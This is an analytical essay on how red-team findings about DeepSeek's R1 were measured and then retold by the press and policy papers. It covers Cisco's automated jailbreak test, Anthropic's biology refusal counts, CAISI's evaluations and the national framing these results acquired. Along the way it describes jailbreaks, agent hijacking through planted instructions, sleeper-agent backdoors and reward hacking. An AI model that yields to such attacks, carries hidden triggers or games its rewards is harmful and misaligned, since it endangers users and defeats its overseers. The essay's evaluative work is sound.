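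A report on misuse that Anthropic published in 2026 supports Amodei's view that the models of early 2025 were not yet dangerous in this way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic wrote that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user carry out dangerous biological research, but that this had changed with its newer models. If Opus 4 could not, R1 almost certainly could not either. The statement does not cover people with only basic technical training, who were Anthropic's main concern when it gave Opus 4 extra protection.

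### What 24 questions can establish

The test used only 24 questions, but the difference in refusals is large. The 95% range for the underlying refusal rate is 5% to 37% for R1-0528 and 29% to 71% for the Claude model that refused 12 questions. If the models faced the same questions, as Clark's description implies, a paired test is possible, but it requires knowing which questions each model refused, and Clark did not publish that.

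If the Claude model that refused 12 questions refused all four that R1-0528 refused, the two models differed on eight questions, with Claude stricter on each, and the p-value is 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.008. If they refused no questions in common, they differed on 16, with Claude stricter on 12 and R1-0528 on four, and the p-value is about 0.08. For the Claude model that refused 13 questions, the corresponding values are about 0.004 and 0.05. R1-0528 was therefore probably more willing to answer than either Claude model, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

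Clark also wrote that R1-0528 fell significantly below an "expected 50% refusal threshold". Its range does lie entirely below 50%, but he did not explain who had set the threshold or why refusing half of such questions should be enough. One of the Claude models refused exactly half, so one more answer would have put it below the threshold too. A developer might accept a 50% refusal rate because expert questions about dangerous biology overlap with legitimate work, such as vaccine research.

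Claude's refusal rate here looks very different from the figures in its system card, where Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave harmless responses to 98% to 99% of requests that clearly broke Anthropic's rules. Those requests were simple, covered many subjects and made the harmful purpose plain, so they were probably easier to recognise as harmful than expert questions about biology. The two tests also measure different things, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Anthropic found that when a request was ambiguous, the Claude 4 models were more likely than earlier models to offer general information instead of refusing.

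The number of refusals therefore doesn't show how many answers were harmful. Some of the 11 or 12 answers from each Claude model, and some of the 20 from R1-0528, may have been too general to help anyone. Clark published no scores for the correctness or usefulness of the answers to these 24 questions.

Clark also did not say whether the Claude results included the filter that Anthropic runs around Opus 4. When Anthropic reran the biology requests from its own safety tests with the filter on, the filter blocked every harmful response. If it was off for the 24 questions, the public version of Opus 4 would have blocked more answers than Clark's figures show. Sonnet 4 had no such filter, because Anthropic was still using it only for the Opus 4 family in September 2025. Clark did not say how Anthropic ran R1 either. DeepSeek's filtered service might have withdrawn some of the answers that the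 model gave without a filter.

Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because Anthropic has not published the test. Anthropic has good reasons to keep it private. The test's questions could help someone plan an attack, and, as Clark argued, developers could train their models to do well on a public test. But in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI of eight companies' tests, Ho and Berg (2025) found that outsiders know so little about most unpublished tests that they largely have to take the companies' results on trust. Ho and Berg suggest that tests by independent bodies may deserve more confidence, because a company has an incentive to underreport the dangers of its own models.

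A company testing a rival's model has an incentive to make it look bad. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, chose the questions for this test and reported the results while asking Congress for tighter limits on chip sales to China. It may also have trained Claude with similar questions in mind, which would give its own models an advantage. But Clark also reported that Claude answered about half of the questions, that R1 beat the newest Claude models on some of the hardest ones and that R1 posed no materially new risk. A company that only wanted to discredit a competitor would probably have left these out, so the counts deserve some trust.

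The results are also unusual because they cover another developer's model. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's biological-risk tests. The exceptions are a few public tests, most of which are now too easy for the best models. As far as Ho and Berg knew, DeepSeek had not said publicly whether it ran such tests. Anthropic's results were therefore some of the only evidence about R1's biological risks.

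The results Clark reported do not show whether R1 was unusually willing to discuss biological weapons by American standards. He gave refusal counts only for R1-0528 and Claude, and Claude was one of the two most resistant models in Cisco's test. Llama and GPT-4o did far worse in that test, but Clark reported no results for models like those on the same 24 questions.

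## How press reports and policy papers retold the findings

Cisco's chart showed that two American models, Llama and GPT-4o, had done almost as badly as R1. Of eight news articles about the test, four gave Llama's attack success rate and two gave GPT-4o's. The policy papers that followed gave neither figure correctly. OpenAI attributed R1's compliance to the attitudes of the Chinese Communist Party, and a Washington think tank wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of requests, when 86% was the share it had failed to block.

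### Headlines before the Cisco test

Journalists were comparing DeepSeek with Western companies before Cisco published its findings. On 29 January, Meyer (2025) described an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, in the Fortune article *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*. DeepSeek's chatbot gave inaccurate answers or no answer to 83% of NewsGuard's questions about the news, which placed it 10th out of 11 chatbots, the other ten of which were Western.

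At least one Western chatbot must therefore have done as badly or worse, but readers could not find out which. Meyer explains that NewsGuard compares chatbots every month but usually doesn't publish their individual results, because it sees the problem as industry-wide. It names a chatbot's score only when it adds that chatbot to the comparison, as it had just done with DeepSeek. Under this rule, a poor score makes headlines for a newcomer but not for an established company. Part of the audit did concern China, because on three of the ten false claims tested, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position without being asked about China.

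Two days later, Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) combined findings from three security companies. Wiz had found that DeepSeek left a database of chat histories open to anyone on the internet, a mistake in how the company ran its servers that has no bearing on what the model refuses. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, had jailbroken R1 with basic techniques. Enkrypt AI had found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write insecure code. As Axios described the findings, only Enkrypt AI's compared R1 with an American model. The article did include a "reality check" that American models could be jailbroken too, although this had become harder with ChatGPT and Claude.

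Axios also reported that Enkrypt AI had obtained harmful content in 45% of its tests of R1. This helps to explain the firm's most quoted finding, that R1 was 11 times as likely to produce harmful output. Tech Monitor identifies the other model in that comparison as o1. If both figures come from the same tests, o1's failure rate was

45% ÷ 11 ≈ 4%

The large multiple therefore owes much to how rarely o1 failed.

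Tech Monitor mainly reported on tests by the Wall Street Journal and several security firms, which found R1 easier to jailbreak than models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a list that did not include Meta. The article also contained two details that most other articles lacked. R1 had refused harmful requests when the Journal's reporter made them without a jailbreak. And DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese firms that had signed a safety commitment with a Chinese ministry in late 2024, while the United States had no national rules on AI safety. The signature is weak evidence of what DeepSeek did in practice, but it complicates a simple contrast of careful American developers with careless Chinese ones.

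### Eight reports of the Cisco test

Cisco's 100% attack success rate was simpler for journalists to report. All eight headlines named DeepSeek, but only Fortune's called it Chinese. The Fortune article, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), began with the "competitive threat" that the company posed. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* identified the company as Chinese in its first paragraph.

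The other six did so in neither place. They were TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims*, Tom's Guide's *Cisco study shows DeepSeek is very susceptible to attacks*, Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* for Futurism, and reports by CX Today, ITPro and SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek was the only outlet to name American products, ChatGPT and Gemini, in its headline.

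The articles differed much more in which of Cisco's figures they passed on.

| Article | Llama (96%) | GPT-4o (86%) | o1-preview (26%) | Other criticism of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro | yes | yes | yes | possible use of OpenAI's models in training |
| TechRadar | yes | yes, under a wrong name | yes | exposed database, data collection |
| Gizmodo | yes | no | yes, as "about one-fourth" | data on Chinese servers, censorship |
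| Tangermann (Futurism) | yes | no | yes | exposed database |
| SecurityWeek | only as the top of a range | only within the range | yes | leaked system instructions |
| CX Today | in words | in words | in words | none |
| Dyos (Fortune) | no | no | yes | censorship |
| Tom's Guide | no | no | no | exposed database, government bans |

ITPro gave the fullest comparison, with figures for all six models, although it misprinted Claude's. It was also the only one of the eight to point out that nobody had direct evidence linking DeepSeek's cheap training methods to the result. TechRadar called Llama's 96% "equally alarming" but attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name looks like a mixture of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

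CX Today wrote, under a headline about Cisco shredding DeepSeek, that R1 had not done "considerably worse" than Llama and GPT-4o. That is a good summary of the comparison with Llama, given a sample of 50 requests, but it slightly understates how much worse R1 did than GPT-4o. The site then presented o1's much better result as an advantage for an American company in "the fight for AI supremacy".

Readers of Dyos saw a gap of 74 percentage points between R1 and the competition, while readers of ITPro could see that the nearest competitor was 4 points away. Comparing R1 with o1-preview is defensible, because o1-preview was the only other reasoning model in the test, but Dyos did not give this reason. The choice more likely came from the way Cisco wrote its post, which named only o1 in the text as a model that had resisted most attacks and left the other results to a chart and a table. Anyone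 working from the text alone would have found only this comparison, which was the least favourable to R1.

Cisco's wording also spread more widely than its numbers. Four of the eight articles quoted the sentence in which Cisco contrasted R1 with models that had shown "at least partial resistance", and two more paraphrased it. Readers who had not seen Llama's figure would hardly have guessed that the phrase covered even Llama.

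TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, a retelling of earlier coverage, contrasted R1 with models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Cisco had tested no Microsoft model, and the article left out Meta, whose Llama had come closest to R1. TweakTown also quoted Alex Polyakov, the head of the security firm Adversa AI, as saying that every method his company tried on R1 had "worked flawlessly". Tangermann instead quoted him as saying that DeepSeek was just another example of how "every model can be broken", which makes R1 sound typical rather than exceptional.

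Some reporters also misdescribed the test. Dyos wrote that the researchers had tested the model with 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 HarmBench items were harmful requests, and Cisco's program wrote the jailbreaks for them. The mistake makes R1 look weaker than the test showed because it suggests that familiar jailbreaks worked every time.

### Jailbreaks alongside data and censorship

Five of the eight articles also discussed DeepSeek's handling of data or its political censorship. These are legitimate subjects for an article about a new chatbot, but their causes and remedies differ from those of weak safeguards. Tom's Guide said that American services such as Perplexity offered R1 while keeping users' data in the United States. That addresses the worry about data stored in China, but it does not by itself make the model refuse harmful requests.

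Tom's Guide also wrote that the combination of security flaws and privacy problems had attracted international attention, and gave the US Navy's ban as an example. Meyer had reported the Navy's warning to its members before Cisco published its test, so Cisco's result cannot have been the reason for it. The Navy had cited concerns about the model's "origin and usage".

Two outlets were more balanced. TechRadar criticised ChatGPT's use of personal data before it turned to DeepSeek's, and did not mention China. Gizmodo warned that complaints about censorship could come across as "gotchas", but thought it fair to say that DeepSeek had built safeguards to avoid questions about subjects like Tiananmen Square rather than to stop harmful answers. That complaint at least connects censorship to the test results. But Cisco didn't say whether it had tested the filtered service or the bare model, so its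 result cannot show what DeepSeek's filter was for.

Of the eight press articles, more left out comparisons with other models than mentioned a threat from China, though eight articles are too few to characterise the press as a whole. The claim that R1's failures revealed something about the Chinese state appeared mainly in the policy papers.

### A think tank's reversed figures

In early 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary that relied on Cisco's test. It correctly stated that R1 had blocked none of the harmful prompts, but it also stated that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of them and Gemini 64%. Those percentages are attack success rates, the shares of harmful prompts that the two models failed to block.

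| Model | Share blocked, according to CSIS | Share blocked in Cisco's test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% |

The mistake turned a gap of 14 percentage points between R1 and GPT-4o into one of 86 and reversed the order of the two American models. If CSIS had misread the other results in the same way, Llama would have appeared to be the safest model in the test, blocking 96% of requests, and o1-preview one of the weakest. The commentary included neither model, so nothing in it would have alerted readers to the error.

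CSIS also wrote that DeepSeek was "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". This is almost certainly a version of Enkrypt AI's finding. In the summary published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the figure described how likely R1 was to generate harmful output. A test in which researchers type requests into a model cannot measure how often criminals exploit it. Enkrypt AI also compared R1 with o1, not with AI models in general.

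CSIS also cited researchers at the security company Check Point, who had reported that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to write software that steals passwords and payment details. If correct, their report is better evidence of misuse than any attack success rate, although it doesn't show that the criminals could not have used another model. CSIS argued that Western models still largely prevented such uses. Cisco's breakdown by subject gives some reason to doubt this, since its program succeeded on 87.5% of the cybercrime requests it put to Claude, one of the two best-defended models.

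The CSIS commentary went furthest in explaining why R1's safeguards were weak. Cisco had suggested that cheap training methods "may have compromised" them. CSIS recast this as a sacrifice of security to the CCP's "desire for speed and influence", but gave no evidence that the party had played any part in how DeepSeek trained R1. It also criticised DeepSeek for an open design that lets users change the safety mechanisms, and contrasted this with the controlled access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer. The criticism applies equally to Meta's Llama models, which the commentary did not mention.

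### OpenAI's submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, a week after Anthropic did the same. In the document, Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described a contest between "democratic AI" and AI built by the CCP (Lehane, 2025). He wrote that R1 was noteworthy as a gauge of this contest, not for its capabilities, which he considered at best equal to those of several American models.

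Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and warned that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. He called the company "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and wrote that Chinese law obliged it to hand over users' data. He also wrote that its models "more willingly" explain how to do illegal or harmful things, including stealing intellectual property and committing identity fraud, and that this reflected the CCP's view that violations of American intellectual property rights are "a feature, not a flaw".

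The only outside source linked on that page of the submission is Cisco's post. The link appears to be on the words "privacy and security" in the sentence before, although Cisco did not test users' privacy. Cisco also made no claim about the CCP, intellectual property or what DeepSeek does with users' data. It did find that R1 complied with harmful requests more often than OpenAI's models, so the words "more willingly" have some support. They are plainly right about o1-preview, but GPT-4o was nearly as compliant as R1, failing on 43 of the 50 requests. Lehane did not tell the White House about this result for his own company's model.

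That omission matters most for his explanation. If R1 complied with 50 requests because of how the CCP regards American property rights, something else must explain why Llama complied with 48 and GPT-4o with 43. Whatever explains those results, such as the difficulty of training any model to resist an automated attack, could also explain much of R1's. Cisco's data cannot rule out an additional Chinese cause, but they contain no evidence of one.

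There is even less evidence on intellectual property. Cisco's sample seems to have left out HarmBench's copyright requests. The closest thing to support for Lehane is DeepSeek's own later report that R1 would write out song lyrics on request. This was a gap in its safeguards, but reproducing lyrics is not the same as explaining how to steal, and a developer might leave such a gap because it cared less about copyright than about other harms. In the same submission, OpenAI asked the government to preserve American companies' ability to train on copyrighted material.

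The phrase "state-controlled" also went beyond what congressional investigators reported a month later. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had strong reasons to look for state control, described significant connections between DeepSeek and the Chinese state, including the company's location in a subsidised technology zone. But it concluded that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept effective control through his majority stake in the companies that own DeepSeek.

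Little of the news coverage distinguished OpenAI's complaints from Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* is an exception. It said OpenAI's warnings were political and economic while Anthropic's concerned biosecurity, and it included Anthropic's caveat that R1 was not an immediate threat. It also observed that neither company had mentioned how a free model might threaten a business that sells access to private ones. Google's submission did not mention DeepSeek.

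### DeepSeek Unmasked

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 16 April 2025 with the support of both parties, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" but included none of the red-team results. It gave four findings in support, none of them about R1 helping users with weapons or crime: DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the CCP, had very probably copied American models through distillation, and appeared to use restricted American chips.

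The staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP knew of Cisco's test, because their report cites it once, to support the statement that DeepSeek, by its own admission, sends users' data to China. Cisco wrote nothing about where the data go. The same footnote also cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, which does, so the claim is still supported despite the error. But a reader who saw only the footnote would think that Cisco, a networking company, had traced the data, when it had tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests.

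The report's one comparison of safeguards contrasts DeepSeek, which it calls a "digital enforcer of the CCP", with American AI companies, "which impose safeguards to limit genuinely harmful content". The supporting footnote cites two pages of product documentation, one on the safety settings of Google's Gemini and one on OpenAI's moderation tool. These pages can show that the companies offer filters, but not how well the filters work or that DeepSeek has none. DeepSeek did run a filter on its own service. The comparison also treats political censorship and protection against harm as though a company must choose between them. BusinessNow.mt, a business news site, repeated the comparison in its coverage of the report.

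Elsewhere, the document cites a written statement to the House Select Committee on the CCP in which OpenAI said that DeepSeek's employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models" to extract their reasoning for use in training. The committee presented this as evidence of theft, which it may well be. The statement also describes an American company's protections failing against a determined user, although those protections were meant to prevent copying, not harmful answers.

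The report says that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, and cites a test in which the AI-testing company Promptfoo counted 1,156 censored questions. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), left out the restriction to sensitive topics and gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". This wording suggests that the chatbot manipulates most of what it writes. In the same release, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

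A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted the report back to the committee in testimony about distillation.

### From Claude to "American AI"

Anthropic's results changed in a similar way when a member of Congress retold them. In June 2025 Clark told the committee that two Claude models refused 13 and 12 of 24 questions about biological weapons. Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan then sent him written questions, which he answered in September. She summarised his testimony as showing that R1 answered such questions with minimal refusal, while "U.S. models like Claude consistently refuse those same requests".

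The first half of her summary is fair, since R1-0528 had refused only four of the questions. The second half is wrong about Claude, which had answered about as many as it refused. It also extends a result for one company's models to American models in general, although Clark had published no counts for other American developers. Stevens then asked how urgent the threat was from models that "lack safeguards", but the actual difference was between refusing a sixth of the requests and refusing half.

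Clark repeated the correct counts in his reply but did not point out that they contradicted her. In the same answers, he told another member that most American models include guardrails while Chinese models like DeepSeek "often lack basic safeguards". His comparison of company policies was better supported. Unlike the leading American companies, he wrote, DeepSeek had published no framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

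Stevens made a second mistake, which is relevant to whose safeguards were at issue. She wrote that DeepSeek's models, "like R1", had been adapted from American open models, particularly Meta's Llama. This is true of two of the small distilled versions but not of the full R1, which DeepSeek built on its own V3 model. Clark had described R1 correctly in an earlier answer and did not return to the point.

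The US government adopted the national contrast on 30 September 2025, when the Department of Commerce announced its own tests of DeepSeek's models, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

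Before Lutnick used this vocabulary, the government's AI plan had already given CAISI the task of assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", according to NIST. In March, OpenAI's Lehane had similarly suggested that the government evaluate American AI against that of "competitors and adversaries", though nothing in the two documents shows that the plan's wording came from him.

The CAISI tests produced new measurements, so Lutnick had stronger evidence than the writers who had relied on Cisco. But his conclusion about "foreign AI" went far beyond what CAISI had tested. The evaluation compared three models from one Chinese company with four from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It included no models from Meta or Google, and none from any foreign country other than China, so the results don't show how a French or Canadian model would have performed.

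NIST's own summary made a similar but smaller leap. Its heading on jailbreaks describes DeepSeek's models as far more susceptible "than U.S. models", but the figure beneath it is for "U.S. reference models", which CAISI chose for the comparison. The summary also placed the jailbreak results between a finding on agent hijacking, in which planted instructions turn an AI agent against its user, and one on the repetition of CCP narratives. Only the last is inherently specific to China. A model from any country can be vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks, and whether DeepSeek's models are unusually vulnerable depends on which American models they are compared with.

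## The case that the developer's country matters

Amodei and Clark, both of Anthropic, made the most developed argument that a model's country of origin matters. The argument holds even if R1 was no easier to jailbreak than Llama, because the US government could require Meta to strengthen Llama's safeguards but has no such power over DeepSeek.

### Amodei's argument from common law

Amodei made this argument in his February 2025 interview with Schneider. He worried that evenly matched rivals would keep advancing AI whatever the risks. Western companies can avoid this, he argued, because a legislature can bring them all under one law, so each knows that the others must take the same precautions. He said even the threat of a law helps, because one visibly careful company gives regulators a reason to act against careless ones.

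No authority has this kind of power over both American and Chinese companies. Amodei called the situation "Hobbesian international anarchy", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that agreements mean little without a power to enforce them. He wanted to try cooperating with China but guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He also said that he was concerned about authoritarian government, not Chinese people, and that his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path.

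The argument describes what a legislature could do, but Meta faced no national rules on AI safety in early 2025 and was as free as DeepSeek to release a weakly defended model. Amodei also accepted the main objection to such rules, that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down. Rivalry with China is therefore one obstacle to the common rules that are supposed to set Western companies apart. Amodei proposed using export controls to widen the American lead, then giving up part of that lead for the sake of safety.

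The US government has since shown that it can stop an American model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The suspension applied to one product and set no general standard. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described an administration still debating how to release the model. An executive order in June also began to set up government testing, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls "voluntary, contested, and incomplete".

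Chinese companies also answer to a government that can make them withdraw a product. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance took AI agent features offline in the summer of 2026 to comply with new rules on humanlike AI services. Beijing has been less demanding about dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4 and other leading models that officials did not consider such releases an unacceptable risk. According to Asia Society, China still lacks a body with clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

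The American and Chinese governments can each regulate their own companies, but neither has settled who should test new models for dangerous capabilities. A narrower version of Amodei's argument is still sound. Congress can decide whether American companies may host or use DeepSeek's models, but it cannot tell DeepSeek how to train the next one.

### Published safety frameworks

Clark based his case partly on DeepSeek's lack of a published safety framework. He said every American frontier developer had one. Such a framework states in advance which test results would call for more protection or a delay.

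He was right about DeepSeek, and the contrast has lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five had signed the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The institute's 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June of that year, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A panel of seven experts gave these grades:

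| Company | Country | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C |
| Meta | United States | C- | D+ |
| xAI | United States | D | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

All five American companies did better on frameworks than all three Chinese ones, which supports Clark. But Mistral, which is based in a democracy, got the same F as DeepSeek, so an authoritarian government is not the only possible reason for lacking a framework. The overall grades also overlap. Z.ai and Alibaba both finished above xAI, though the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. That explanation counts against the view that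 only Western companies operate under effective rules.

A framework is also worth less if the company can rewrite it. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. In 2025 the institute listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, but a year later its panel found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to decisions about release. Outsiders could still notice these retreats because the companies had published their commitments, whereas DeepSeek has never announced a threshold that outsiders could hold it to.

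DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) found it similar to the Seoul commitments. Of these companies, only Zhipu had signed at Seoul. It is disputed whether DeepSeek has stayed involved. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the company was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025. A reader commented that this "round" was only a plan for future work, which companies had not signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it had carried out the first pledge. Even if the reader is right, neither that disclosure nor the R1 safety tests that Guo and colleagues published commit DeepSeek to anything about its next model.

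The Chinese government's guidance has gone further. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in 2025, discussed open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. A third version followed in 2026. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the risks of AI-assisted biology and of people losing control of AI systems. But guidance is not legally binding. China added no new legal requirements when it revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

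Some Chinese companies have changed their practices without publishing a framework. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in the Kimi models and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, though the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly preparing and checking training data. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. Chinese developers appear to differ from one another, so DeepSeek's record cannot stand for all of them.

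Clark's complaint about openness has held up better than any general claim that Chinese developers do nothing about safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state-backed research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. CAICT rated nine as medium risk but anonymised most of its results, so outsiders could not tell how DeepSeek's two models had done. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), Chinese industry insiders said that nobody should judge their safety work through a Western lens. That may be fair, but outsiders need published results to judge the work by any standard.

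### Political training as evidence of choice

Clark also argued that DeepSeek had intervened in its models mainly to make them conform to Party doctrine. If so, DeepSeek knew how to shape a model's answers, and R1 discussed weapons because the company had other priorities, not because it lacked the skill to prevent this.

There is good evidence of political training. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. The rates were low, however. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

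CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that researchers found censorship in copies of R1 they ran themselves, so DeepSeek's filter cannot be the whole explanation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives an example from R1-0528, which its researcher accessed through an outside provider. Asked in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model named none and praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures.

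Chinese regulation helps explain why DeepSeek did this. To launch a model legally, a company must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the model must meet the agency's standards. The version released in March 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. This version took effect only in November 2025, after R1's release, but in 2023 the government had already told developers to teach their models those values, according to The Washington Times (2025).

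The best evidence linking R1's behaviour to China's political system is that a developer there must pass a political test before launch but faces no equally demanding test on biological weapons. It therefore has an obvious reason to work harder on political compliance. Clark himself wrote in mid-2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project disputed this, arguing that the state puts its own political security first. Both could be right, since a government can worry about biological weapons and still test its companies mainly on politics.

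But the evidence does not show that DeepSeek could have given R1 strong safeguards just by choosing to. The company did train the model against harm, and jailbreaks could defeat even its political training. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), a researcher used them to get past R1's usual refusals on politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek could evidently shape R1's answers to ordinary questions, but that is easier than making a model withstand a determined attack. Clark's inference therefore applies better to his own biology questions, where he mentioned no jailbreak, than to Cisco's 100% attack success rate.

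The difference between models' answers in Chinese and English also suggests that developers have Chinese regulators and users in mind more than foreign ones. In CAISI's later tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

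### Censorship, manipulation and state control

Writers who treat R1 as a Chinese threat often group together three issues that each need separate evidence: its compliance with harmful requests, its censorship, and the possibility that someone has designed it to harm users.

| Behaviour | Evidence needed | Evidence on DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Answers to harmful requests, compared with other models' answers | High compliance, but close to some American models in Cisco's test |
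| Censorship | Refusals and slanted answers on political subjects, compared with other models | Strong |
| Deliberate manipulation | Hidden harmful behaviour, and signs that someone put it there on purpose | None that establishes intent |

A test that Clark described shows how censorship could affect users who never ask about politics. Anthropic had R1-0528 moderate online content, with minimal instructions about what to remove. The model's decisions reflected known Party restrictions. Both versions of R1 also rated posts more harshly for criticising human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. Clark published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

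The results on foreign governments are also a reason to doubt that every bias was deliberate, because the Party would gain little from protecting the US government from criticism. More likely, R1 learned from its political training to treat criticism of any government as suspect. The bias would be a problem for a company using R1 as a moderator whether or not it was deliberate, but a side effect of training would not show that the developer meant to harm users.

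The same caution applies to computer code. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and more often when a request mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive. This is the closest thing to evidence of sabotage, but political training could produce such errors without anyone intending them, and CEIAS discusses the finding under the heading "spillover effects".

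Lehane's warning that the Chinese state could compel changes to DeepSeek's models is plausible, because the state's rules on political content already govern how models must answer. American companies have more freedom to refuse government demands. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek seems very unlikely to publicly refuse the Chinese military. But the suspension of Fable 5 shows that American companies' independence is also limited.

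If DeepSeek were compelled to change the model, the effect would depend on how people use it. DeepSeek could alter the version on its own servers at any time, but not the copies that users have already downloaded. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters for data is "who owns and operates" the server.

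That leaves the possibility that DeepSeek hid something in the weights before release. Clark cited Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a particular signal appears. He argued that users have to trust the developer because tests can miss such behaviour. This is a stronger reason to care about a model's origin than any jailbreak figure, since a developer's independence from its government affects how far people can trust it. But the argument would apply equally to a Chinese model that refused every harmful request, so R1's compliance with such requests doesn't strengthen it.

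### Managing risk at home and the incidents of 2026

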